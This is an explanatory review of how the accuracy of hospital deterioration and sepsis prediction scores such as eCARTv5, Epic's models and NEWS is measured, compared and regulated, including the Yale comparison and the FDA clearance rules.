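The mismatch can also make a score look worse than it is. A patient without sepsis who stays for a week gets 672 scores, any of which could be a false alarm, while only the last 32 scores of a septic patient can count as correct alarms. This effect was small at Tufts because most patients without sepsis left within eight hours. It could be larger on general wards, where nearly everyone stays for days.

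### Why the prediction-level result is so low

An AUROC of 0.62 is poor, but the way Tuttle and colleagues averaged it probably explains much of the drop from 0.86. Their method was:

average AUROC = Σ n(t) × AUROC(t) / Σ n(t)

Here n(t) is the number of patients observed at hour t after arrival, and AUROC(t) compares only those patients with one another. *Two-step interpretable modeling of Intensive Care Acquired Infections* (2023) uses the same weighting for predictions of ICU-acquired infections. The more common method pools the readings from all hours and calculates one AUROC, which also compares a reading from hour 3 with one from day 3.

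Pooling readings from different times raises the AUROC of a score that tends to be high soon after arrival, if sepsis is also concentrated then. At Tufts, both sepsis and high scores were concentrated in that period, with 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reaching the threshold, compared with 1.7–2.9% later. For example, if 20 of 100 early readings and 2 of 100 late readings precede sepsis, a score that rates every early reading "high" and every late reading "low" has an AUROC of 0.5 within each period, because it can't distinguish between readings from the same period. The average is also 0.5. When the readings are pooled, the AUROC is 0.73, because most cases are early and most non-cases are late.

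Statisticians have long known that accuracy measured across pooled groups can differ from accuracy within each group. Janes, Longton and Pepe show this with simulated data, and advise adjusting for the group when it affects the scores of people without the event. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) recommends reporting accuracy at each decision time rather than one pooled AUROC.

Other hospitals' results suggest how much the averaging matters. The gap between encounter-level and prediction-level AUROC was 0.24 at Tufts, but it was much smaller in two studies that appear to have pooled all hours. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUROC of ESM version 2 in four US health systems was only 0.03 to 0.07 lower at the prediction level than at the encounter level, with a four-hour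 horizon. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap at Mass General Brigham, a large health system in the Boston area, where the AUROC was 0.89 at the encounter level and 0.84 at the prediction level, with an eight-hour horizon.

If the Tufts gap had been as small as the others, the prediction-level AUROC there would have been about 0.8. Hourly averaging probably explains most of the remaining difference, though not necessarily all. The other hospitals had also trained the model on their own patients and defined sepsis somewhat differently. Tuttle and colleagues could settle the question by pooling their own data.

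The 4% PPV is more robust. Wong and colleagues found prediction-level PPVs of 3–5% with a 12-hour horizon, so the large number of false positives does not depend on hourly averaging.

It isn't obvious which AUROC is right. A nurse choosing whom to see next compares the patients on the ward now, some of whom arrived this morning and some last week. The pooled AUROC is closer to that comparison, but it also gives the score credit for reflecting that new arrivals are at higher risk, which the nurse already knows. The hourly average removes that credit, so it better measures what the score adds to knowing when each patient arrived.

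Mixing different kinds of patients has a similar effect at the encounter level. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Much of the score's apparent performance came from separating patients who were ill enough to stay from those who weren't, a decision the emergency doctors had to make anyway.

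### What silencing does to measured accuracy

After an alert goes out, many hospitals silence further alerts on that patient for some hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour silence, the average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to chance. They think this happens because patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which blocks alerts closer to the onset of sepsis.

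Suppose a study counts an alert as false if sepsis does not begin within eight hours, and silences the score for eight hours after each false alert. If a patient's score triggers an alert at 2:00 and sepsis begins at 11:00, the alert counts as false because it came nine hours before sepsis. The next alert cannot come until 10:00, an hour before sepsis, even if the score was high all night. In practice, the 2:00 alert may have prompted a nurse to check on the patient.

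The 0.53 also needs careful reading because of how the analysis may treat silenced readings. If an alert goes out at 2:00 and sepsis begins at 9:00, staff have seven hours' warning, which is ample. But if the analysis treats the silenced readings from 3:00 onwards as low scores, it records one success followed by a string of misses. An AUROC measures how well a score ranks patients, and a silenced score no longer ranks them. The share of septic patients who had at least one alert in time and the number of alerts sent each day would be more useful measures.

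Silencing alerts doesn't make them more accurate. Wong and colleagues also simulated silencing them for eight hours. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the positive predictive value stayed low.

### Choosing the event

Warning scores are meant to find patients who need urgent treatment, as *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* points out. But researchers usually test them against ICU admission, cardiac arrest or death, some of which are easier to predict than others.

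*Predicting clinical deterioration in the hospital* (2013) compared models built to predict different events among 59,643 ward patients at one academic hospital, who had 109 cardiac arrests, 291 deaths and 2,638 ICU transfers. The researchers built one model for each type of event and a fourth for all three combined, then tested how well every model predicted each type of event within 24 hours.

| Event used for testing | AUROC across the four models |
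| --- | --- |
| Death | 0.73–0.82 |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.74–0.76 |
| ICU transfer | 0.68–0.71 |

The event used to build the model had fairly little effect on how well it detected each outcome, and the event used to test it mattered more. A developer can therefore report a higher AUROC for an unchanged score by testing it on deaths instead of transfers. Transfers also dominate combined events because they are much more common, with more than six for every death or arrest in this study.

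ICU transfer is probably hard to predict partly because it also depends on doctors' decisions and free beds. If a score flags 20 patients and doctors would move 10 of them to the ICU if they could, the PPV is 50% when 10 beds are free. If only four are free and the other six patients recover on the ward, the PPV is 20%, although the score and the patients are the same.

Some researchers also count calls to the rapid response team as deterioration events, and these calls can outnumber the other events. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* predicted deterioration from the messages that hospital staff send one another. Of its 6,214 deterioration events, 66.3% were rapid response calls, 28.2% were ICU transfers and 5.5% were cardiac arrests.

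Counting emergency team calls as deterioration is circular if staff can already see the score. In a hospital that follows the Royal College of Physicians' advice, a NEWS2 of 7 should bring a team with critical care skills to the bedside. A study that counts that visit as deterioration treats a response triggered by NEWS2 as a successful prediction. This favours NEWS2 over a new score that is calculated on the same ward but hidden from staff, because the hidden score can't trigger calls. Messages between staff raise a similar problem, since some may well express the worry that leads to the call.

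Sepsis has the same weakness because most definitions rely on doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues tested one model against three standard definitions and got encounter-level AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. The timing of predictions also affects AUROC. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of an early ESM whose AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers excluded predictions made after doctors had begun planning treatment.

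### Choosing the horizon

A longer horizon raises the PPV even if the alerts stay the same, because more of them are followed by an event within the horizon. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the prediction-level PPV was 2% with a four-hour horizon, 5% with 12 hours and 24% when any sepsis later in the stay counted. The AUROC fell slightly, from 0.86 to 0.83, because later events are harder to predict.

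The right time horizon for counting events depends on how staff will respond to an alert. If a team goes to the bedside, an event six days later does little to justify the visit. If staff only add the patient to a list for closer observation, as Wong and colleagues suggest, it is fair to count events over the whole stay. Positive predictive values calculated over different horizons are not comparable, and a hospital comparing two vendors' brochures could easily miss this.

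### Patients whom treatment saves

A good alert can also lower a score's measured accuracy. If a doctor responds to the alert with treatment that prevents the event, the database shows an alert with no event after it, which counts as a false positive.

If a score flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses another 20 who deteriorate, its positive predictive value (PPV) is 40% and its sensitivity is 67% (40 of 60). If treatment prevents deterioration in 15 of those 40, the records show only 25 events among the flagged patients and 45 in total, so the measured PPV falls to 25% and the sensitivity to 56%. A worse score that flagged only patients whom staff could not help would not have its measured PPV or sensitivity reduced in this way.

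Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, argue that many comparisons between machine learning and older scores are unfair. If a hospital already responds to the older score, the patients it saves count as non-cases in the data, and a new model may learn to find the patients nobody could save. In records from King's College Hospital in London, age predicted death within 24 hours far better than low haemoglobin, which did no better than chance. Yet low haemoglobin can be a sign of treatable bleeding, and nobody can treat age. Logan Ellis and colleagues question whether a doctor called about an anaemic patient should see the oldest patient on the ward instead.

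The haemoglobin example is weaker evidence than it seems. Many hospital patients have had mild anaemia for months, so haemoglobin might predict death within a day poorly even if nobody ever had a transfusion, and the experiment can't separate this explanation from the effect of transfusions. The argument is still sound, but the size of the effect depends on how well the treatment works. If staff ignore most alerts or arrive too late, treatment will remove few true positives. The same effect can also mislead hospitals that later recalibrate a score on their own records.

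As a statistical remedy, *Prediction under interventions* (2023) estimates how accurate a model would be if, for example, nobody received the treatment. Researchers stop following each patient once treatment departs from that scenario, then give extra weight to similar patients who remain. This works only if the records show why some patients got treatment and others didn't. That condition is hard to meet on a ward, where a doctor may act because a patient "looks awful" and give oxygen, fluids and antibiotics at the same time.

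### What silent mode solves

Silent mode removes part of this problem because staff can't react to a score they never see. Live alerts can prevent events or create them. For example, a doctor who sees a sepsis alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders count toward the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, because their hospitals were already using the model. However, the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch from the older version, so the effect was probably small.

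A silent test also uses data as they arrive, whereas old records can list a blood result under the time when a nurse drew the blood, before anyone could have read it.

Staff still treat patients during a silent test, often because of another score. When they rescue a patient whom the silent score flagged, that patient counts as a false alarm. Switching off the other score would solve this, but few hospitals would accept the risk. Wong and colleagues write that their sites couldn't run both versions silently because they relied on one for care.

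Nor can a silent test show whether the alerts would help. Schuler and colleagues work out how much it can show. Suppose staff respond only to the first alert in each stay. If an alert multiplies each flagged patient's risk by ρ, the expected number of events is:

events with alerts = events without alerts − (1 − ρ) × true positives

In the best case, ρ = 0 and every true positive becomes a prevented event, which would be 8,351 events in the Kaiser data. If the response cut the risk by a quarter (ρ = 0.75), the alerts would prevent about 2,090. A silent test measures the true positives but not ρ. The formula also assumes that ρ is the same for everyone, which is doubtful because some patients are too ill to benefit.

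Schuler and colleagues tested the ceiling in a simulation. Each simulated patient was a point that drifted along a line under random forces, and an event occurred when the point crossed a boundary. Treatment pushed the point away from the boundary, but failed if the point was already moving too fast. They first estimated each alert system's ceiling from silent data, then ran a simulated randomized trial with 1,000 patients in each group.

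| Alert threshold (predicted risk) | Alerts expected from silent data | Alerts in the trial | Most events preventable, from silent data | Events prevented in the trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 908 | 907 | 702 | 606 |
| 40% | 435 | 495 | 348 | 74 |
| 60% | 136 | 152 | 98 | 0 |
| 80% | 21 | 24 | 13 | 27 |

The silent data predicted the number of alerts well but the benefit poorly. At a threshold of 40%, the alerts prevented about a fifth of the events they might have prevented, presumably because many came too late for the intervention to work. The benefit in the last row exceeds the ceiling only by chance, because there were so few patients. The exact numbers don't matter, since real patients aren't points on a line, but the simulation shows that a score can flag most of its true cases before the event and still help almost nobody.

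### Reporting and bias checklists

Two checklists cover studies like these. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, lists what researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model, whether they used regression or machine learning. PROBAST is a tool for judging the risk of bias from a study's participants, inputs, outcome and analysis.

The TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline can help readers see the choices researchers made in a study, but it doesn't prescribe those choices. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues both followed it when they tested ESM version 2, and both reported encounter-level and prediction-level results. However, one team used horizons of 4 hours, 12 hours and the whole stay, while the other used 8 and 24 hours.

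## Comparisons of several scores on the same patients

The counting method, the horizon and the choice of event all affect an AUROC, so a hospital learns little from comparing vendors' published figures. It learns more when researchers calculate every score for the same patients at the same moments and check them against the same events.

Yale New Haven Health had a practical reason to compare the scores. According to the Yale Daily News, its hospitals had long used the Rothman Index but had begun to question it because staff responded inconsistently to the alerts. Epic was also offering the EDI at no extra cost.

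### The Yale New Haven comparison

Edelson and colleagues compared eCARTv5, the EDI, the Rothman Index, NEWS, NEWS2 and MEWS on 362,926 stays at Yale's seven hospitals between March 2019 and November 2023. The patients were adults who spent time on a medical or surgical ward. Two of the hospitals were major academic centres and two were community hospitals with no teaching role. The events were ward deaths and ICU transfers within 24 hours. Since the team didn't exclude patients receiving palliative care, some of the deaths were probably expected.

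The EDI updated more often than the other five scores, so the team paired each EDI score in the record with the latest value of each of the others. They then picked one of these sets at random from every stay, calculated the AUROCs, and repeated this 100 times with new random picks.

The scores have different scales, so the team also needed comparable thresholds. They used NEWS as the reference because it is public and has two official alert levels, 5 and 7. For moderate risk, they chose the threshold on each score with sensitivity closest to the 51.5% of a NEWS of 5. For high risk, they chose the one with specificity closest to the 98.5% of a NEWS of 7. When two scores have the same sensitivity, a higher PPV means fewer false alerts, and when they have the same specificity, it means more events detected.

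| Score | AUROC | Moderate threshold | PPV | Median lead time (hours) | High threshold | PPV | Median lead time (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 94 | 17.3% | 22 | 97 | 23.3% | 11 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 6 | 8.7% | 28 | 8 | 15.8% | 6 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 5 | 9.5% | 31 | 7 | 19.1% | 8 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 41 | 6.9% | 20 | 24 | 16.6% | 0 |
| EDI | 0.808 | 41 | 6.3% | 31 | 54 | 14.5% | 1 |
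| MEWS | 0.757 | 3 | 8.2% | 26 | 4 | 16.9% | 5 |

At the moderate thresholds, eCARTv5 produced about 5 false alerts for each true one, NEWS about 10 and the EDI about 15. eCARTv5 had the highest AUROC at all seven hospitals. NEWS had a higher AUROC than the EDI at all seven, by 0.012 to 0.057.

MEWS looks better in the PPV columns than it should. Its scale is so coarse that the threshold closest to matching NEWS caught only 43.7% of the readings before an event, and its PPV of 8.2% is easier to reach at that lower sensitivity. NEWS2 may look slightly worse than it should, because in practice a clinician decides which patients need its second oxygen scale. The team had to apply a rule instead, switching scales once a blood test showed high carbon dioxide in a patient on oxygen.

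Edelson and colleagues give two likely reasons why eCARTv5 performed best. It uses boosted trees, which handle combinations of measurements and missing values well. It also has dozens of extra inputs, including trends, which probably reduce false alarms in patients with long-standing abnormalities such as atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. Two of its most important inputs, the highest breathing rate and lowest systolic pressure of the past day, appear in none of the other five scores.

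The order of the middle three scores is much less certain. Their AUROCs are nearly identical, and the Rothman Index beat NEWS at three of the seven hospitals. *Partial VOROS* (2025) re-analyzed the Yale curves for these three scores to find which would catch the most events if a hospital could act on only a limited number of alerts and required a minimum PPV. NEWS2 did best with few alerts and a high required PPV, the Rothman Index with few alerts and a lower required PPV, and NEWS once the hospital could respond to more than 5% of readings.

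The exact boundaries are doubtful because the re-analysis set the event rate at 4.6%, which is the share of stays with an event. The Yale curves describe individual readings, and only about 1.1% of those preceded an event. But the three curves cross whatever the event rate, so none of these scores is best for every hospital. By contrast, eCARTv5 had a higher PPV than the others at any given sensitivity.

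### The same threshold per reading and per stay

The Yale study reports results both per reading and per stay, and the NEWS figures show how far apart these can be.

| | NEWS of 5 or more | NEWS of 7 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings before an event that NEWS flagged | 51.5% | 31.5% |
| Stays with an event that NEWS flagged | 84.2% | 67.3% |
| All readings that NEWS flagged | 6.0% | 1.8% |
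| All stays that NEWS flagged | 31.8% | 14.2% |

A threshold of 5 misses about half of the readings taken in the day before an event but only about one in six patients, because one high reading is enough to flag a patient's stay.

The per-stay figure is also generous because it uses the highest score at any time before the event, with no 24-hour limit. At a NEWS of 5, a quarter of patients who deteriorated had their first alert more than 110 hours before the event. An alert that early may have had nothing to do with the later decline. NEWS also flagged nearly a third of all patients at some point, so a ward that wants to catch 84% of deteriorating patients this way has to assess many patients who will not deteriorate.

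Thresholds that match per reading don't necessarily match per stay. At its moderate threshold, the Rothman Index flagged as large a share of pre-event readings as NEWS did, but only 70.7% of the patients with an event, possibly because its low scores persist in the same patients. At the high threshold, 8,967 of the EDI's 37,996 alerts were for patients who deteriorated, a per-stay PPV of 23.6%, compared with 21.8% for NEWS. The PPVs in the main table are therefore not enough on their own to compare the scores, though the EDI's higher per-stay PPV doesn't make it better, since it caught only 53.7% of events.

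The team therefore also plotted the share of patients each score flagged against the share of events it caught. eCARTv5 was the most efficient, NEWS came second and the EDI was among the least efficient. At the moderate threshold, eCARTv5 would have caught 66 fewer deteriorating patients than NEWS, but it would have triggered alerts on 41,540 fewer patients.

### What the lead times measure

The median lead times in the main table count missed events as zero, which can make the Rothman Index and the EDI seem to warn too late. At its high threshold, the Rothman Index caught only 47.5% of events. More than half of its lead times were therefore zero, so its median was zero no matter how early its alerts came.

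The same applies to the EDI, which missed 46.3% of events at the high threshold. Its median of one hour is among the shortest lead times for the events it caught. eCARTv5 missed 23.9%, so its median of 11 hours is more typical of the events it caught. The comparison shows that eCARTv5 gave useful notice for more patients, but most of that advantage could come from catching more events rather than flagging them sooner. Reporting the share of patients flagged and the median lead time among them would have separated these two effects.

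### Conflicts of interest and other objections

Edelson owns part of AgileMD, which sells eCART, and she and Churpek earn royalties from their patent on it. Churpek took part in the statistical analysis. A colleague from Edelson's department in Chicago had full access to the data and took responsibility for the accuracy of the analysis.

Other facts make a rigged result unlikely. Six of the nine authors worked at Yale, which could have used the EDI at no extra cost. Yale New Haven Health (2024) states that it introduced eCART at its seven hospitals in January 2024 because of these findings. But the paper appeared nine months later, when Yale also had a reason to want its choice to look right. eCART's developers have no stake in NEWS, which makes the finding that NEWS outperformed the EDI more credible, but they do benefit from a poor result for the EDI, eCART's most widely used competitor.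 A repeat of the comparison by researchers with no stake in any of the scores would address this problem.

One objection is that the EDI and the Rothman Index ran live, while the team calculated the other four scores afterwards from stored records. Those records include corrections and backdated vital signs that are unavailable to live scores. Churpek and colleagues measured this effect for eCARTv5 on 162,335 stays and found an AUROC of 0.817 with live scores and 0.825 with recalculated scores. The difference of 0.008 is about a tenth of eCARTv5's lead over the EDI at Yale.

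A score in live use can also look less accurate if staff act on it and prevent events, because the correct warnings then count as false alarms. Rapid response nurses received mobile alerts at four of the Yale hospitals. If this had hurt the EDI much, the gap between it and eCARTv5 should have been wider at those hospitals. The gap was between 0.067 and 0.098 there and between 0.075 and 0.139 at the other three, so responses to the alerts don't explain the result. This comparison can't detect any effect of staff simply seeing a score in the record.

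The strongest reason for caution about the EDI's low rank is that it appeared to outperform NEWS in earlier studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, which predicted different events over different time horizons. At Vanderbilt, two-thirds of the events were rapid response calls, which Edelson and colleagues think could have favoured the EDI if staff saw it when deciding whether to call. They also note that those studies counted every reading, which lowers all the AUROCs but doesn't by itself explain a change in the scores' order. It is quite possible that the EDI is better than NEWS at predicting calls in the next few hours but worse at predicting transfers and deaths within a day.

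Epic cited the Vanderbilt result in its reply to the Yale study. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic deterioration index falls short*, a spokesperson said that the EDI had predicted deterioration better than NEWS and MEWS three and six hours ahead. The spokesperson also pointed to better patient outcomes at Stanford and at RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, which is a separate claim from the one about accuracy. The spokesperson did not dispute Yale's figures and said that Epic's customers are free to use whichever model performs best for them.

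Amol Verma of the University of Toronto, who wrote the commentary accompanying the paper, called the evidence for early warning scores "surprisingly thin", according to Inside Precision Medicine. He said that many scores had never been tested outside the hospitals that built them, few were openly shared, and only a small number of studies had shown better patient outcomes. The point about outcomes also applies to eCARTv5, because a comparison on stored records can show only that it ranks patients better.

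### Why eCARTv5 did less well in the larger validation

In the validation on 1.77 million admissions, eCARTv5's AUROC was 0.834 (0.835 in the FDA's record), compared with 0.895 at Yale. NEWS was lower by almost the same amount, at 0.766 compared with 0.829. Because the two scores are very different, the shared drop is probably due to the patients or how the studies counted, not to either score.

Churpek and colleagues used every reading, 132.9 million in all, whereas the Yale team used one random reading per stay. Suppose nine patients have 40 readings each and a tenth, who is frail and stays for weeks, has 640. The tenth patient supplies 64% of the data if researchers use every reading, but 10% if they use one per stay. Patients with long stays often have abnormal vital signs for days without an event, so they are harder to rank. Churpek and colleagues got similar results when they resampled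 the data to allow for repeated readings. Their description suggests that they resampled whole stays, in which case long stays kept their extra weight.

The published figures give a rough idea of how much the counting matters, because Yale was one of the three health systems in the larger validation.

| Health system | Admissions | eCARTv5 AUROC | NEWS AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | 246,949 | 0.861 | 0.775 |
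| R2 | 592,504 | 0.872 | 0.808 |
| R3 | 930,008 | 0.807 | 0.744 |

The paper doesn't identify which system is Yale, but eCARTv5's AUROC there can't have been above 0.872. At least 0.02 of the 0.06 difference therefore arose within Yale's hospitals, from the counting method or the years each study covered. The rest may come from the other hospitals. R3 supplied more than half of the admissions and had the most gaps in its breathing-rate trends. The period also matters a little. The AUROC was 0.824 for admissions up to 2019 and 0.849 from 2020, and the Yale data are nearly all from the later years.

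eCARTv5's advantage over NEWS was almost identical in the two studies, at 0.066 and 0.068. Since the studies share authors, a score and some of the same patients, they are not two independent confirmations. One odd entry in the paper puts eCARTv2, the older regression version, ahead of eCARTv5 in R3, although the text reports that eCARTv5 won at every hospital. The eCARTv2 figures for R2 and R3 were probably swapped, as the results on later admissions fit the reverse order.

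Results at specific thresholds are more useful to staff than the AUROC. At a score of 93, eCARTv5 detected 51.8% of pre-event readings with a PPV of 9.0%, compared with 5.4% for a NEWS of 5 at a similar sensitivity. This means about 10 false alerts per true one instead of 18. In the 205,946 later admissions, for which the system calculated eCARTv5 in real time, the AUROC barely changed, at 0.828, but sensitivity fell from 51.8% to 48.8% at the moderate threshold and from 38.6% to 33.7% at the high one.

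eCARTv5 beat NEWS in every group of patients that Churpek and colleagues examined. Its AUROC ranged from 0.810 in heart failure to 0.909 in obstetric patients. A single threshold still worked unevenly. According to the FDA record that Innolitics reproduces, a score of 93 caught 52.3% of pre-event readings in White patients, 48.1% in Black patients and 46.6% in American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

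### A newer comparison from Taiwan

Cheng, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission*, compared their own models with NEWS and MEWS in patients moving from an emergency department to a ward. They developed the models on data from two large hospitals and tested them on 54,515 patients at a third hospital in the same group. The outcome was cardiac arrest, mechanical ventilation or ICU transfer within 48 hours.

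| Method | AUROC at the third hospital |
| --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | 0.82 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.77 |
| NEWS | 0.67 |
| MEWS | 0.65 |

Logistic regression led NEWS by 0.10, and boosted trees led it by 0.15. The models used blood tests, medical histories, treatments and two sets of vital signs, and were fitted to local patients, so most of the gain seems to come from better data and local fitting, not from a more complex method. The comparison also puts NEWS at a disadvantage, because Cheng and colleagues calculated it once, on admission, and then looked 48 hours ahead, whereas hospitals use NEWS to score patients repeatedly. The study supports using a richer model to decide who is safe to send to a ward, but it can't show how the same model would compare with NEWS over the following days.

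### What the pooled results mean for one hospital

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled seven studies of the EDI with 542,983 patients and found an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 pooled from three sites in Epic's own documentation. Epic's sepsis model performed worse than the company reported, with a pooled AUROC of 0.65 compared with Epic's 0.76–0.83.

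The seven studies supplied 15 groups of patients, and the results varied far more than chance would allow. Patel and colleagues report an I² of 97.2%. I² estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than sampling error:

I² = (Q − df) / Q

Q measures how widely the results scatter around the pooled value, relative to their precision, and df is the number of results minus one. With 15 results, chance alone would give a Q of about 14. An I² of 97.2% corresponds to a Q of about 500.

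I² can be as high as 97% even when the AUROC varies little, because very large studies estimate an AUROC so precisely that a gap of 0.02 between two hospitals counts as real variation. The range is therefore more informative. The AUROCs ran from 0.63, in 500 patients with COVID-19, to 0.85 at one Yale hospital, and 14 of the 15 were between 0.72 and 0.85.

A hospital considering the EDI should expect an AUROC somewhere in that wide range. The 95% confidence interval around the pooled value, 0.77–0.80, describes uncertainty about the average hospital, so it doesn't show what a single hospital will get. Only seven of the 15 results lie inside it. Differences in study methods account for some of the spread, since the share of patients with an event ranged from 2.5% to 26.3%. But the Yale study used the same software, event and analysis at every hospital, and the EDI's AUROC still ranged from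 0.727 to 0.856.

Yale's seven hospitals supplied about two-thirds of the patients in the meta-analysis, so its average isn't an independent check on the Yale result. The meta-analysis also can't show whether the EDI performs better than NEWS, because it didn't pool NEWS results from the same patients.

Thresholds also perform differently between hospitals. In a study at the University of California San Diego, an EDI of 60 had a specificity of 92%, while at Yale the lower threshold of 54 had a specificity of 98%. Differences in patients or in counting could explain this, but a hospital that copied San Diego's threshold without checking it could easily misjudge its workload. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently first and set thresholds from their own results. A few months of silent running may not be enough for a small hospital, which at a 4.6% event rate needs about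 2,200 stays to collect the 100 events researchers usually want as a minimum.

### What FDA clearance shows

According to Edelson and colleagues, the FDA had cleared two of the AI scores for ward deterioration by October 2024. It cleared the Rothman Index in 2018 and eCARTv5 in June 2024. It had not cleared Epic's EDI, although Epic's record system covered 48% of US acute care beds in 2022. No peer-reviewed study describes how Epic developed and first tested the EDI.

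Both cleared scores went through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. eCARTv5's comparison product was CLEWICU, software that predicts breathing failure and unstable circulation in intensive care patients. The FDA accepted that the difference between the two products raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness. It also considered the Rothman Index software as a reference, because that software gives a risk score for ward patients.

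The evidence for eCARTv5 was the validation on old records, the test on new admissions and a study of whether staff could use the display correctly. For this class of software, the FDA requires companies to:

- describe the algorithm and test it on independent data
- use clinical data that represent the intended patients
- report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values
- assess the risk that users misread the output
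- state the expected performance on the label.

None of these rules requires a company to beat a free score such as NEWS or to show that patients live longer. At Yale, the cleared Rothman Index ranked patients no better than NEWS, so clearance isn't evidence that a product is worth buying. Clearance does require a company to disclose its product's accuracy, which hospitals can then check.

Whether a score needs clearance depends on the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that exempts some decision support software from device regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions. It must display or analyze medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic devices,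 according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The condition most relevant to ward scores is that professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software (quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

A nurse can check how a NEWS2 total was calculated but can't do the same for boosted trees that use 97 inputs, especially when a patient may soon need intensive care. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that uses health records to detect deterioration and alert staff is a medical device.

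The January 2026 revision replaced that guidance and loosened some of the rules. According to The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* adds that the agency will use enforcement discretion for certain prediction software, meaning it may choose not to apply the device rules. Deterioration scores usually recommend neither a diagnosis nor a treatment, so the relief for prediction software matters more to the companies that make them.

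Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes the overall framework as intact, so opaque ward scores probably still count as devices. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA made these changes without first asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

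## Independent tests of the Epic Sepsis Model

Outside researchers have tested both versions of the Epic Sepsis Model (ESM). They found version 1 much less accurate than Epic had reported, and Epic has since rebuilt the model.

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs in response to an infection. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the US, and patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are less likely to die. No single test confirms it, so researchers counting cases in hospital records have to choose a set of rules for identifying them.

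Sepsis-3, the current international definition of sepsis, dates from 2016 and requires an infection plus failing organs. Wong and colleagues applied it in a typical way. They counted an infection as suspected if the records showed an order for a culture (a laboratory test for microbes in blood or another body fluid) and at least two doses of antibiotics around the same time. The patient's score on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives points for problems with the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys, also had to rise by at least 2 between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it. For example, a patient meets the definition if a doctor orders a blood culture and starts a course of antibiotics on Tuesday morning, and by evening a kidney test (creatinine) has risen from 1.0 to 2.1 mg/dL.

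Under these rules, a patient doesn't count as a sepsis case if no doctor suspected an infection. An early warning could help these patients most, but studies that define sepsis this way can't show whether a model finds them.

### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a penalized logistic regression, a method that discourages large weights to avoid fitting chance patterns. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

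Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63.

At a threshold of 6, the ESM flagged 6,971 patients (18%), including 843 of those with sepsis, for a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of sepsis cases, so the model caught less than twice as many as chance. Staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they had responded to every alert and looked only for sepsis that began within the next four hours, they would have had to make 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation.

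Results at other hospitals were similar to Michigan's. In data that Patel and colleagues obtained for nine of them, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* describes a comparison of the ESM with the much simpler SIRS criteria, which count abnormal temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white cell count. The ESM was more accurate at its highest thresholds, but it missed more cases and gave later warnings.

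### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan result. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also said the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that the model would probably have found 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

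The choice of threshold doesn't explain the AUROC, which is the same at every threshold. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital used 6. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at 6 and would have missed more.

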